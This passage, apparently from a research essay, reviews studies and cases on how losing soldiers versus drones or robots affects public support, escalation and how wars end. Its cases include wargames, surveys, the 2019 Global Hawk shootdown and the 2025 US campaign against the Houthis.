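A cumulative casualty total can only rise, so by itself it can't explain why support for a war sometimes recovers. In *War, casualties, and public opinion* (1998), Gartner and Segura reanalysed the Korean and Vietnam data and found that recent casualties also matter, particularly when losses are accelerating. People also notice losses from their own area, and Gartner and Segura (2021) found that casualties broken down by date and home town explain opinion better than the national total does.

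Althaus (2014) reports that researchers at the time considered recent casualties the more important influence on support for a war. But Bahador and Walker, in *Did the Iraq War Have a Body Bag Effect?*, analysed more than 400 polls from the first six years of the war and found that cumulative casualties explained falling support better, both as violence grew and as it subsided.

The disagreement matters for a government that replaces soldiers with robots partway through a war. If public opinion depends on recent losses, the switch could win back some support within months. If it depends on total losses, earlier deaths would continue to hold support down, and the robots could only slow its further decline.

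Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler proposed a different explanation in *Success Matters*, a 2005 article on Iraq. They argue that Americans will tolerate mounting casualties as long as they expect to win, and that even small losses become intolerable when they don't. The Korean War offers some support for this argument. According to an essay from History News Network, American support for the war fell to 39 percent by December 1950, after a series of defeats by Chinese forces, then recovered when American troops resumed the offensive, even as their deaths passed 20,000. Sidman and Norpoth (2012) also found that the prospect of victory affected public opinion, using rare surveys from the Korean and Vietnam wars that asked about it.

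Louis Klarevas disputed the argument in an exchange with two of its proponents, *Casualties, Polls, and the Iraq War* (Klarevas, Gelpi and Reifler, 2006). In June 2006, 54 percent of Americans in one poll expected the United States to succeed eventually in Iraq, yet around 60 percent disapproved of how President Bush was handling the war. Klarevas also pointed to an earlier survey in which Feaver and Gelpi asked how many American deaths would be acceptable to stop Iraq acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The average answer was about 30,000 because a few people gave very high numbers, but the median was 500 and the most common answer was 100.

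Both sides could be partly right, since a person can expect to win and still think the war is killing too many soldiers. If expected success matters as much as Gelpi, Feaver and Reifler think, replacing soldiers with machines won't guarantee public patience, because support would also fall if the machines kept losing. If Klarevas is right that deaths matter more, using machines would remove much of the public pressure to end the war.

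None of these studies shows that falling support ends a war. Majorities disapproved of Bush's handling of Iraq for most of the period after April 2004, yet the United States sent more troops in 2007 and didn't finish withdrawing until the end of 2011. Unhappy voters may also want to escalate rather than leave. The History News Network essay cites a 1994 RAND study that found this reaction to the deaths in Korea.

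The evidence on how democracy affects when wars end is also mixed. Scott Bennett and Allan Stam found in 1998 that after about 18 months of war, democracies become far more likely than autocracies to quit. Weisiger finds that wars settle sooner when the losing side is more democratic. But in Ramsay's data, wars involving a democracy were less likely to end after any given battle, except when a democracy had started them. That exception rests largely on Israel's wars.

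### Democracies that buy their way out of casualties

Governments tried to fight with equipment instead of people long before they had drones. Jonathan Caverley's *Democratic Militarism* (2014) argues that voters might encourage this because relying on expensive equipment shifts the burden of war from the people who would serve to the people who pay most of the taxes. The typical voter pays less than an equal share of those taxes because he or she earns less than the average income, which a few very high incomes pull up.

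Suppose the average income is $60,000, the typical voter earns $40,000, and everyone pays the same tax rate. If a fleet of robots costs $300 per person, a 0.5 percent tax pays for it. The typical voter then pays $200 for $300 worth of military force and doesn't risk being drafted. Caverley concludes that such voters will support larger arsenals and more aggressive policies than they would if they bore the full cost.

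This challenges the idea that democracies avoid war because the public bears the burden, and it suggests why a democracy might persist with a poor strategy. Caverley argues that the United States fought in Vietnam with heavy firepower because this placed less of the burden on the average voter, even though more labour-intensive methods might have suited a counterinsurgency better. Fighting this way can make a war easier to continue even if it is less effective.

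Caverley's theory is mainly about how democracies arm and when they use force, so it applies only indirectly to war termination. It also depends on who pays for the weapons. If a government financed its robots by cutting pensions or raising taxes on ordinary goods, the typical voter might bear more than an equal share of the cost and tire of the war sooner. As Vietnam showed, an army rich in equipment can also still lose tens of thousands of people. A more fully automated war would test Caverley's argument better than any war in these datasets.

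### What death counts can't separate

Battle deaths usually rise with both the cost of fighting on and the evidence about resolve and capability, so a study that relates deaths to settlement measures the combined effect of all three.

Suppose a given number of deaths raises the chance of settlement by 4 percentage points. In one case, 3 of those points come from what the battle reveals about strength and 1 from the higher cost. In another, 2 come from the cost and 2 from the evidence of resolve. Historians would find the same 4 points in either case. If robots fought the same battle, most of the effect might survive in the first case and very little in the second.

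The components may also offset each other. Deaths can make a government want peace and its public want revenge, so an estimate near zero, like Ramsay's for unequal losses, could be the sum of two strong, opposing effects. Both effects would probably be weaker if machines were lost instead of people, but we can't tell from the statistics which would weaken more.

To separate the components, researchers would need data on wars in which equipment losses and deaths varied independently, and they have little. Weisiger used Rosella Cappella's figures on spending in 30 wars to measure how destructive a war was, not to test whether expense brings peace. Min's record of captured objectives gets closer to isolating information about capability, but people died taking those objectives, so it also partly reflects the human cost.

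Future datasets may leave out many machine wars. Correlates of War, the project whose list of wars underlies most of this research, includes only wars with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths, and its founders called the taking of human life "the primary and dominant characteristic of war". Two countries could destroy each other's robots for years without meeting that threshold. The list would include only the machine wars that also killed many people, and these would be a misleading guide to the rest.

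## Surveys and wargames on drone losses

Experimenters can separate the effect of losing soldiers from the effect of losing equipment, which historians can rarely do with past wars. They describe the same incident to several groups, change only whether the lost aircraft had a crew, and compare what the groups want to do next. Almost all of these experiments concern whether people would use force or escalate, so any conclusions about war termination are mostly inference.

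### One downed aircraft

In 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone and, a month later, a Russian jet, and Russia reacted very differently to the two losses. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame of Drones*, sought to explain such differences by running seven wargames with 28 people who had military experience, half of them in air defence or drone operations. Small teams played the planning staff of an American regional air headquarters. In the scenario, a fictional country called Katunia fires a missile at an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over a neighbouring US ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three read that it was an MC-12 and that all four crew members died. Each team had 30 minutes to write a plan for its commander.

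None of the teams that lost a drone recommended military strikes, while all three that lost a crew did. The drone teams proposed steps such as a diplomatic protest, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force near the border. Two of the teams that lost a crew wanted to bomb military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Even these teams chose their targets to limit Katunian casualties.

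Seven games are very few, but such a clean split is unlikely to be luck. If three of the teams would have chosen strikes no matter what they lost, there was only a 1 in 35 chance that random assignment would put exactly those three in the crewed games.

Lin-Greenberg offers two reasons for the restraint. Losing a drone rather than a crew gives planners less reason to weaken the enemy's forces. It also makes them less angry, and angry people take more risks. The discussions support both reasons. People who had lost a drone joked about it, and one asked where to bury the survivors. An army colonel whose team had lost a crew said that the gloves were off. But the teams talked more about preventing the next attack than about revenge. Those that lost a crew never mentioned money, though the crewed MC-12 costs about $17 million and the Predator drone just over $4 million.

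The wargames changed two things at once, whether the aircraft had a crew and whether anyone died. A survey experiment in *Remote Controlled Restraint* (Lin-Greenberg 2019), the doctoral dissertation behind the article, separates them. In the experiment, 78 American officers considered a scenario in which a rival had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft in international airspace. The aircraft was either a Global Hawk drone or a U-2 whose pilot had died, been captured or been rescued. The officers chose from five responses, ranging from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site.

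When the pilot died, 57 percent of the officers chose the airstrike, compared with 32 percent when American forces rescued the pilot, 26 percent when the enemy captured the pilot, and 21 percent when the aircraft was a drone. Each of the last three groups had only 19 officers, so the difference between 26 and 21 percent is one officer. The 2022 article reports a larger survey of 158 officers, who also favoured milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived.

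Lin-Greenberg put the same question to 1,609 members of the American public and scored their answers from 1 for no action to 5 for an airstrike. The average was 3.49 when the pilot died, 3.22 when the pilot was rescued and 2.57 when the aircraft was a drone. About 70 percent of the gap between a fatal loss and a drone loss therefore remains when the pilot is rescued. Lin-Greenberg suggests that firing at a crewed aircraft shows a willingness to kill, and that people treat the pilot's survival as luck.

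That makes these answers harder to use in a bargaining model. A rescued pilot adds very little to *c*, the cost of fighting. People were responding to the attack as well as the loss, so their wish to retaliate doesn't measure how costly they found the loss.

Some respondents still wanted to look strong when only a machine was lost. Among officers who read about the drone, 42 percent explained their choice by a need to show resolve or protect American interests. The share was the same among officers who read that the pilot survived, but rose to 65 percent among those who read that the pilot died. Only 15 percent of the public wanted to do nothing about the drone, though the most popular response was a diplomatic protest.

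### More confrontations, but milder ones?

In 2016 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, asked people whether they would support sending an aircraft into a crisis, whether they would support shooting one down, and how they would respond after losing one. The survey, reported in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force* (Horowitz, Scharre and FitzGerald, 2017), described a territorial dispute in which each side might send military aircraft into the disputed area. Half the respondents read about drones and half about crewed aircraft. CNAS surveyed 259 Americans and 263 Indians through an online work platform, and 656 people it counted as experts, nearly half of whom had served in the military.

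*Drone Use Influences Choice to Start or Escalate Conflicts*, a summary by the American defence association AFCEA, gives figures that appear to be the experts' responses. Almost 70 percent would send drones into the disputed area, while 38 percent would send crewed aircraft. More would shoot down the other side's drone (71 percent) than its crewed plane (58 percent). If they lost an aircraft of their own, 23 percent would retaliate for a drone and 67 percent for a crewed plane.

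The American public gave similar answers on retaliation, with 23 percent supporting it for the loss of a drone and 64 percent for a crewed aircraft. They made a sharper distinction about shooting, with 72 percent willing to shoot down a drone and 45 percent a crewed aircraft. Nearly 52 percent would send drones. CNAS writes that support fell "by 10 percent" for sending crewed aircraft, but it probably fell *to* 10 percent, because CNAS also describes this gap as much larger than the 27-point gap on shooting.

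The retaliation question asked about shooting down the next military plane the other country sent, whether or not anyone was aboard. Some respondents who refused to risk killing a pilot over a lost drone might have supported destroying a drone in return, so the 23 percent figure may understate how many wanted to respond in kind.

Indian respondents distinguished less between drones and crewed aircraft. They were more willing than the Americans to escalate over a drone, and their answers about the two types of aircraft showed a statistically significant difference only on whether to send them. CNAS suggests that Indians may be more used to cross-border clashes. Across the samples, people with military service were also more willing than others to escalate over a drone. If familiarity with conflict has this effect, people several years into a war may care less whether an aircraft had a crew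 than Americans reading about a first incident do.

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) uses wargames, surveys and case studies of American and Israeli drone operations to argue that drones make confrontations more frequent but each one less likely to escalate. Confrontations are more frequent because leaders risk less by starting them. They are less likely to escalate because drones gather intelligence that can head off a larger conflict, drone attacks offend the target's honour less, and leaders retaliate less when they lose a drone. Schleusener's review of the book, *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes its phrase for the result, "more but milder conflicts".

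According to MIT News' *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg sees the largest effect in crises below the level of war. He treats the predictions as probabilities because future leaders could act differently. He also warns of moral hazard: leaders who think drones are cheap may get into more confrontations.

Whether more but milder confrontations are safer overall depends on how the steps combine. As a rough test, we can treat the share of people who approve of each step as the chance that it happens. The officers' figures come from three of Lin-Greenberg's experiments with the same 78 people, on bombing a chemical weapons plant, dealing with an intruding aircraft and responding to a shootdown. The retaliation figure for crewed aircraft assumes that the pilot died.

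| Step | Officers, drone | Officers, crewed | Experts, drone | Experts, crewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the aircraft | 63% | 31% | 70% | 38% |
| Shoot it down | 51% | 10% | 71% | 58% |
| Retaliate with force | 21% | 57% | 23% | 67% |
| All three | 7% | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The experts' answers imply that using drones makes the whole chain slightly less likely. The officers' answers imply that it makes the chain nearly four times as likely, mainly because they were five times as ready to shoot down an intruding drone as an intruding jet. The officers' figures go against the theory even once the aircraft is in the air, since a drone flight has an 11 percent chance of ending in retaliation, compared with 6 percent for a crewed flight.

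This is only arithmetic on officers' survey answers about three unrelated scenarios. Approval isn't the same as a decision, and in a real crisis a foreign government would decide whether to shoot. But the arithmetic shows why restraint after a loss, the best-supported part of the theory, isn't enough to establish that drones make crises safer.

### Do drones make fighting more popular?

A government that can lose machines instead of soldiers might find it easier to win public support for a war. Walsh and Schulzke (2018), in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested this with survey experiments on Americans. They found that Democrats were less supportive of using force than Republicans, but supporters of both parties preferred drone strikes to sending ground troops.

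Walsh and Schulzke connect this to the settlement range. They argue that drones lower their owner's costs, which could encourage it to start or continue wars, and that accurate strikes raise the opponent's costs. When A alone has drones, the range would therefore narrow only if *c*A fell by more than *c*B rose. For example, if both costs start at 0.2 and drones cut A's to 0.05 but raise B's to 0.3, the width of the range falls only from 0.4 to 0.35. The range also moves in A's favour, from between *p* − 0.2 and *p* + 0.2 to between *p* − 0.05 and *p* + 0.3.

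Drones themselves may not make force more popular. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, point out that leaders may choose drones where ground troops would be in most danger. People who read about a drone strike may therefore imagine a different conflict from people who read about a ground raid. McDonald and Walsh ran three experiments in which they told respondents that the weather had determined whether drones or troops were used. Support for military action was the same for both.

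Results were also mixed in Lin-Greenberg's experiment on the chemical weapons plant. Respondents read that the mission had a moderate chance of success and a 50 percent chance of coming under attack. Among the officers, 8 percent would send ground forces, 31 percent would send crewed bombers and 63 percent would send drones. Among 303 members of the public, the figures were 61, 52 and 57 percent, with no statistically significant differences. In a separate experiment, people preferred soldiers or crewed aircraft with a high chance of success to drones with a low one.

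These results may differ from the CNAS survey's because drones matter most when the reason for fighting is weak. CNAS described a territorial dispute and gave no other purpose for the flight, whereas many people thought stopping a hostile state from making chemical weapons was worth the risk to soldiers. If so, machines would prolong public support most for wars that voters regard as marginal. But these experiments measure approval of a mission, and a voter who approves of a drone strike today might still want to end the war after three years of such strikes.

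### Threats to keep fighting

Zegart's work on drones and coercion bears more directly on how wars end, because it concerns a government's ability to keep up pressure. Zegart argues, against the usual view of costly signals, that low costs can make a threat more believable in a long conflict because the target knows the sender can carry on. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems’ Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* summarises the savings as "blood, treasure, and reputation". Drones put no pilots at risk, cost less than equivalent crewed aircraft, and are more likely to have public support at home.

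Zegart also argues that precise strikes make punishment more certain, and draws on criminology, where certainty often deters people more than severity. Traffic-light cameras, for example, have reduced violations more than extra police patrols and higher fines, even when the camera fines were lower. By the same reasoning, a government that ignores the threat of an invasion it doesn't expect might give in to small strikes it expects to continue for years.

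This works best when only one side has the drones. If both sides automate equally, each can easily sustain the fighting and make the same believable threat to continue, which leads to a longer war of attrition. Zegart expected one-sided confrontations to remain common. In her survey of 259 senior foreign military officers, 80 percent thought no more than 50 countries would have armed drones within a decade.

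In the survey, the officers also rated what makes a threat credible on a scale from most to least important. Zegart concludes that costly signals are less credible than theorists assume, and that states can use drones to show resolve in new ways.

These answers show that the officers doubted costly signals, but they don't show that such signals fail. The doubts are still a serious problem for the theory, because a costly signal works only if the target recognises that a bluffer wouldn't copy it. But an officer who gives troop movements a low score on a questionnaire might take them more seriously when the troops are at the border. Zegart accepts that a survey can't reproduce the stakes of a real conflict. The doubts may also not be universal, since the American respondents in Quek's experiment did find some costly threats more believable.

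To learn whether the signals fail, researchers would need to compare real threats with how the targets responded. Pfundstein Chamberlain tried this for American threats, and Sechser's objections show how few usable cases there are.

### From one lost drone to a long war

Recent experiments have moved from remotely piloted drones to autonomous weapons, but they mostly test whether people accept the weapons. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied how much control a person had over a weapon. They measured Americans' support for using force, their trust in the system and how much they blamed the operator when a mistake killed civilians. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) extends this research to several countries, because earlier experiments relied on American respondents and often on terrorist targets, which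 may have inflated approval. Alparone, Kantorowicz and Klein (2025), in *Comparative public attitudes about drone strikes*, ran experiments in Italy, Poland and Germany.

Rudolph, Haggerty and Thurner, in *Examining public support for Ukraine’s defense against autocratic aggression*, come closer to the question of how long people will support a war. Their experiments with 10,011 people in the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Italy found strong support for Ukraine's sovereignty in every country. These countries mainly contribute money and equipment to the war, so their publics are in a position a little like that of a country whose machines do its fighting. The comparison is limited because their own territory isn't at stake.

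An experiment in July 2022 asked Ukrainians to choose between strategies with different losses and outcomes. They rejected political and territorial concessions no matter how many deaths resistance would cause. If people refuse to give up territory to save lives, replacing soldiers with machines would do little to change the terms they accept. But the experiment took place five months into the full-scale invasion, and opinions can change over a long war.

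No published experiment appears to have tested whether people would accept different peace terms if their army were losing machines rather than soldiers. In a simple experiment, respondents could read that their country was in the second year of a war and had just lost a town, along with either 1,000 soldiers or 1,000 robots. They would then accept or reject a particular ceasefire. Because the lost territory would be the same for everyone, any difference between the two groups' answers would come from whether soldiers or robots were lost.

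Results for the loss of a single aircraft may not apply to repeated losses. One wargame participant called the Predator mostly disposable, which makes sense for a country that has plenty of them. Lin-Greenberg expects harsher responses if repeated losses start to limit what a military can do, and expects countries with small fleets to reach that point sooner. In a long war, machine losses might therefore cause little reaction for months, then a strong one when stocks run low. The experiments do not show whether a government running low would escalate or negotiate.

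Weaker pressure to retaliate may also mean weaker pressure to settle, because the death of a crew both raises the cost of fighting and makes people angrier and more determined. In the bargaining model, costs are relative to the stakes, so if anger makes winning seem more valuable, the same losses count for less.

In the earlier example of the defended village, losing the soldiers raised the government's expected cost of fighting on from 0.2 to 0.3, while losing the robots raised it only to 0.22. If the soldiers' deaths also make the government value victory 50 percent more, its cost relative to the value of victory is 0.3 ÷ 1.5 = 0.2, the same as before the loss, so losing the robots would raise the relative cost more. The two losses have the same effect when anger over the deaths raises the value of victory by about 36 percent.

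The wargames show that this anger exists, but not how strong it is or how long it lasts. Teams had half an hour to respond after learning of four deaths. In a war, anger may fade while the losses continue, which would fit Weisiger's finding that settlement becomes more likely after sustained fighting but not after short spikes. The experiments may therefore capture early reactions, when deaths are most likely to encourage fighting rather than peace.

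These results probably apply best to the period after a ceasefire, when shootings are isolated incidents again. If drones patrolled the ceasefire line instead of soldiers, shooting one down would be less likely than shooting a soldier to provoke an airstrike and restart the war. But each side would also be more willing to shoot, so the ceasefire would have to withstand more violations.

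## Drone shootdowns and one-sided drone campaigns

Governments have lost enough drones in real crises for us to check whether leaders react as the people in those experiments did. Most have not retaliated militarily, though not always because nobody was aboard. These shootdowns are evidence about escalation. Campaigns in which one side risks mostly machines and the other risks people are better evidence about how fighting ends. The American campaign against the Houthis in 2025 is a useful test of whether material costs can end such a campaign.

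### Three incidents

In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. The drone cost well over $100 million, more than most crewed fighters. *How Many People Will Be Killed?* (Lemire, Mascaro and Riechmann 2019) reports that military advisers settled on strikes against three sites in Iran, and that President Trump called them off after hearing that they would kill about 150 people. Trump said killing so many people over an unmanned drone would not have been proportionate.

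Trump had drawn the same distinction earlier that day, before making the decision. According to a White House transcript, he pointed out that nobody was in the drone and added, "It would have made a big, big difference." He is unlikely, then, to have invented the reason afterwards. But the loss of one drone brought the United States within minutes of bombing Iran, and Trump had other reasons to hold back. He suspected that an Iranian officer had fired by mistake, and he had long opposed another war in the Middle East. The United States instead imposed new sanctions and reportedly carried out a cyberattack.

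Iran may have made a similar distinction when choosing its target. WOAI (2019) reports an Iranian claim that a US Navy plane with 35 people aboard was flying near the drone and that Iran chose not to shoot it down.

Six months later, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed a militia backed by Iran, bombed the militia's bases two days later, and in January 2020 killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. The contractor's death doesn't fully explain the American response, because a crowd also stormed the American embassy compound in Baghdad between the bombing and Soleimani's killing. But the difference between the responses to the drone's loss and the contractor's death fits what Trump said about the drone.

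In March 2023 two Russian jets dumped fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and one struck its propeller, forcing the operators to bring it down in the water. Senator Lindsey Graham wanted the United States to threaten to shoot down Russian jets that came near American aircraft, but the government summoned the Russian ambassador, released video of the encounter and soon resumed its flights. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said that the United States did not seek armed conflict with Russia. That reason would also have applied to a crewed aircraft, so compared with the 2019 case, this one is weaker evidence that the United States held back because the drone had no crew.

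In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO jets shot some of them down. Russia denied targeting anything in Poland and did not retaliate for the drones it lost. NATO responded by strengthening its air defences in the east. Later that month three Russian fighters flew into Estonian airspace. MIT News notes that NATO aircraft intercepted them without trying to shoot them down, and Estonia expelled a Russian diplomat.

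NATO governments may have been more careful with the jets because they had pilots. A pilot can also see an escort, hear a warning and turn round, whereas a one-way attack drone has nobody aboard to warn and may be carrying a warhead. Shooting it down may be the only way to stop it.

Governments can also hide the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crewed aircraft, because a dead or captured pilot makes silence much harder to maintain. Lin-Greenberg notes that Russia denied losing any aircraft when Turkey shot down the Russian drone in October 2015. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month and the pilot died, Russia bombarded Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and imposed sanctions on Turkey. During the Cold War, the United States usually refused to acknowledge its lost drones, even when its rivals paraded the wreckage. But secrecy can't explain American restraint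 in 2019 or 2023, because the United States acknowledged both losses almost immediately.

### Are drones sent where leaders care least?

These incidents are hard to compare because leaders choose when to send drones. Gartzke and Walsh observe that drones encourage governments to use force where the risk of casualties would otherwise outweigh the benefits. If leaders send drones mainly into disputes they care little about, they will seldom retaliate for losing one, whether or not they would have retaliated for losing a crew.

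Suppose a government retaliates for 60 percent of the aircraft it loses in important disputes and 20 percent of those it loses in minor ones, whether or not they carry a crew. It loses 50 crewed aircraft, 40 of them in important disputes, and 50 drones, 10 of them in important disputes. It will retaliate for 52 percent of the crewed aircraft and 28 percent of the drones, even though the presence of a crew does not affect its decisions.

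The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A government might send drones over an enemy's most sensitive sites because it wouldn't risk a pilot there, and the enemy might then react more strongly to drones than to crewed flights elsewhere.

Comparing incidents within a single crisis reduces the problem. If Iran's account is true, the drone and the Navy plane were in the same area on the same day, so the stakes were nearly identical. Turkey's two shootdowns came a month apart, during the same Russian intervention in Syria. But Russia might have reacted more strongly to the jet partly because it was the second aircraft Turkey had shot down. The experiments avoid the problem by assigning the type of aircraft at random. Their results agree with these cases, which makes it more likely that the absence of a crew itself encourages restraint.

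### Long campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen

The United States carried out drone strikes in Pakistan from 2004 to 2018, mostly against al-Qaeda, the Taliban and their allies near the Afghan border. Walsh (2018), in *Is Technology the Answer?*, reports that the number of strikes rose from 36 in 2008 to 122 in 2010. The targets also widened from al-Qaeda leaders to lower-ranking militants and groups whose main enemy was the Pakistani government. Walsh argues that low costs encourage this kind of expansion. The strikes put no pilots at risk, and because they were covert, they received less scrutiny from Congress and the press.

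Most of the militants couldn't reach the United States, and Walsh suggests that they tried to coerce Pakistan instead. Its government was sharing intelligence for the strikes, and attacks on Pakistani cities might persuade it to stop. This adds a motive to the explanation in *The drawbacks of drones*, in which the strikes drove militants into cities, where civilians were the easiest targets.

Walsh also argues that the strikes pushed separate militant groups together. American operators often couldn't tell which group a militant belonged to, so members of groups that the United States had no wish to attack were also in danger. They then had less reason to avoid America's enemies, who could offer them money, safe havens and advice on avoiding drones. This weakens coercion as a way of ending a conflict, because militants have to believe that the strikes will stop if they stop fighting, and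 an attacker who can't identify its targets can't convincingly promise that.

The evidence on whether the strikes reduced violence is mixed. *The Impact of U.S. Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (Johnston and Sarbahi, 2016) finds that the strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly terrorist attacks between 2007 and 2011. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) estimates that the programme reduced insurgent attacks in the area it covered by 9 to 13 a month, from about 21 a month in the year before. The damage from the strikes was too small to explain this drop, much of which Mir and Moore attribute to militants changing their behaviour because they expected to be hit. *Estimating the Impact of Drone Strikes on Civilians Using Call Detail Records* (Bertolotti, Milliff and colleagues, 2025) cites other studies that find violence rising in the short term or spreading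 to new places.

Some of these results are compatible. If militants moved from the tribal areas to the cities, attacks could have fallen in the area the drones covered while rising elsewhere. But all these studies measure violence during a campaign, and a group that attacks less often hasn't necessarily become more willing to settle.

The campaign in Yemen lasted almost as long. Bertolotti and colleagues report that regular American drone strikes began there in 2009 and averaged about one every 12 days between 2013 and 2022. Neither campaign ended in an agreement with al-Qaeda.

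Low American losses removed one reason to stop both campaigns, but that doesn't show they kept the campaigns going. The United States wasn't seeking a deal with al-Qaeda, so the lack of a settlement doesn't show that drones prevented one by keeping losses low. The war in neighbouring Afghanistan lasted almost twenty years even though more than 2,400 American service members died in it. Strikes in Pakistan became less frequent after 2011 without any American pilots dying, so a government can scale back a campaign with few losses for other reasons, such as running out of important targets or facing objections from the host country.

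People who lived near the strikes bore costs that the United States could easily overlook. Bertolotti and colleagues used mobile phone records to follow people near 74 strikes in Yemen between 2010 and 2012. About 5 percent of phone users near a strike left the area for at least a day, and roughly a quarter of those who left stayed away for more than a month. People left even when a strike killed no civilians. As in the war of attrition model, costs that the combatants ignore do not shorten a campaign, and they add up for as long as it lasts.

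### The campaign that stopped after 52 days

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls most of northern Yemen, began attacking ships in the Red Sea in November 2023, saying they were supporting the Palestinians in Gaza. The Biden administration bombed them for a year without reaching a settlement. The Houthis suspended their attacks in January 2025 because of a ceasefire in Gaza. On March 15, 2025, President Trump began a much more intense campaign, Operation Rough Rider, to restore freedom of navigation and end the threat to shipping.

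The United States carried out more than 1,100 strikes before stopping on May 5. In an assessment for CTC Sentinel (2025), Gregory Johnsen puts American losses at at least seven Reaper drones and two F/A-18 fighters. The fighters were lost in accidents at sea, one in a failed landing and the other when it rolled off an aircraft carrier turning to avoid an attack. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, writes that no American service members died.

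The Houthis seem to have become better at hitting the drones. *Trump administration strikes on Houthi rebels have cost $200 million* (Baldor, 2025) lists seven Reapers lost between March 31 and April 22, three of them in the final week. Each cost about $30 million. Defense One (2025) counts nearly two dozen Reapers lost in the conflict since 2023, and an opinion article in The New York Times puts the loss at about 7 percent of the American fleet.

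Lost drones made up a small share of the campaign's cost. The seven Reapers cost about $210 million, while estimates put the munitions at more than $1 billion and the whole operation at close to $2 billion. The campaign is therefore a better test of how material costs in general affect bargaining than of how machine-borne costs do.

Even $2 billion is only about a quarter of 1 percent of a year's American defence budget, so the price alone is unlikely to have worried the government much. The shortage of munitions was more serious. Middle East Eye's *US spent $1bn bombing Yemen but failed to gain air superiority*, which summarises American newspaper reporting, says that planners feared the campaign was using up precision weapons they might need to defend Taiwan. The military had planned for up to ten months of fighting, which at the early rate would have used about $10 billion of munitions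 and lost 55 Reapers. The price of a missile that factories can't quickly replace understates the loss from firing it, because the missile won't be available for a more important war.

### What the truce settled

Oman mediated the truce. Its Foreign Ministry's *Oman announces ceasefire agreement between Washington and Sanaa* (2025) states that neither side would target the other, including American vessels, in the Red Sea and the neighbouring strait, and that this would ensure freedom of navigation. Defense One reports that the Houthis did not agree to stop attacking ships they considered helpful to Israel. They also kept firing missiles at Israel. In July 2025 they sank two cargo ships, neither American, and the United States did not resume its strikes.

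Trump presented the truce as a victory, telling reporters that the Houthis had "capitulated" and that the United States would take their word, according to DW. But he also praised their ability to withstand punishment, and officials told reporters that he was ready to move on.

The truce has several other explanations. The Sana'a Center's *US Leaves Yemen Worse Than It Found It* emphasises pressure from Saudi Arabia, which Trump was due to visit a week later. Saudi officials reportedly warned that coming to Riyadh while bombing the Houthis was "playing with fire". Two Iranian officials cited by JINSA said Iran had persuaded the Houthis to stop because it was negotiating with the United States over its nuclear programme. The United States also had no ally ready to fight the Houthis on the ground, so more bombing was unlikely to remove them from power. The Houthis gave up little, since they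 hadn't attacked a commercial ship for several months before the truce.

Trump's visit may best explain why the campaign stopped in early May, and Iranian pressure may help explain why the Houthis agreed. Neither explains very well why the United States accepted so much less than it had demanded. If the bombing had broken the Houthis' will, the United States should have been able to get protection for all shipping. The narrow terms suggest that American leaders no longer thought the wider aim was worth pursuing.

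Fear of American deaths was probably part of that cost. Atalayar's *The United States ends attacks on the Houthis* reports that several F-16s and an F-35 narrowly escaped Houthi air defences, and quotes officials who said this made American casualties a real possibility. The lost Reapers may have added to this fear, since each was further evidence that the Houthis could hit aircraft. Machine losses can therefore influence a government by showing that people may be next, even if it hardly minds losing the machines. Because pilots were also at risk, we can't tell from this campaign how the United States would have acted if it had been short of munitions but certain that no pilot would die.

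The US military said its strikes killed hundreds of Houthi fighters, and the Yemen Data Project, a monitoring group, counted at least 206 civilian deaths in April alone. These deaths may have made the Houthis more willing to accept a truce, though they conceded little. Johnsen argues that the Houthis win as long as they are not defeated. They survived six wars with the Yemeni government between 2004 and 2010 and then seven years of bombing by a Saudi-led coalition, and they now have more reason to believe they can outlast the United States.

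The campaign shows that a government can stop fighting after losing mainly equipment, and those losses probably contributed to the decision. It is much weaker evidence that such losses would end a war over something vital, because the United States could leave without losing territory and had a more important use for its weapons elsewhere. The Houthis' behaviour also fits Pfundstein Chamberlain's view that weak states resist American threats because they expect the United States to give up eventually.

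### When the weaker side has drones

The Houthis also had drones, but armed groups have rarely won concessions with them. Doctor and Walsh (2021), in *The Coercive Logic of Militant Drone Use*, examined the Houthis, Islamic State and the Lebanese group Hezbollah and concluded that they used drones mainly as tactical aids. Of 208 Islamic State drone attacks recorded in Iraq and Syria in 2017, fewer than 5 percent were aimed at critical infrastructure. Most hit vehicles and troops in places the group was trying to defend.

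The Houthis came closer to a coercive strategy. They carried out 115 drone attacks between April 2018 and October 2019, 62 of them against civilian airports or critical infrastructure. Saudi Arabia kept fighting, but the United Arab Emirates had withdrawn its forces from Yemen by February 2020. Doctor and Walsh think the threat of attacks on Emirati airports and infrastructure probably contributed to the withdrawal, along with the declining prospect of victory.

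A sustained bombing campaign needs bases, repair crews and intelligence, all of which a stronger enemy can attack. Drones are also a poor way to show resolve because no attacker has to die. Doctor and Walsh suggest that groups may prefer suicide bombing for attacks on civilians partly because it signals resolve much more clearly.

Their article came out before the Red Sea campaign, in which Houthi drones and missiles cut commercial traffic to less than half its usual level. The US Navy often fired missiles costing $1 million to $2 million at weapons that cost $10,000 to $20,000. Cheap machines can clearly impose large costs on a rich opponent, but the Houthis did not achieve their stated aim of changing Israel's conduct in Gaza. Most of the costs fell on shipping companies, their customers and foreign navies, none of which could meet the Houthis' demands.

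## Ukraine: machines at scale in an unfinished war

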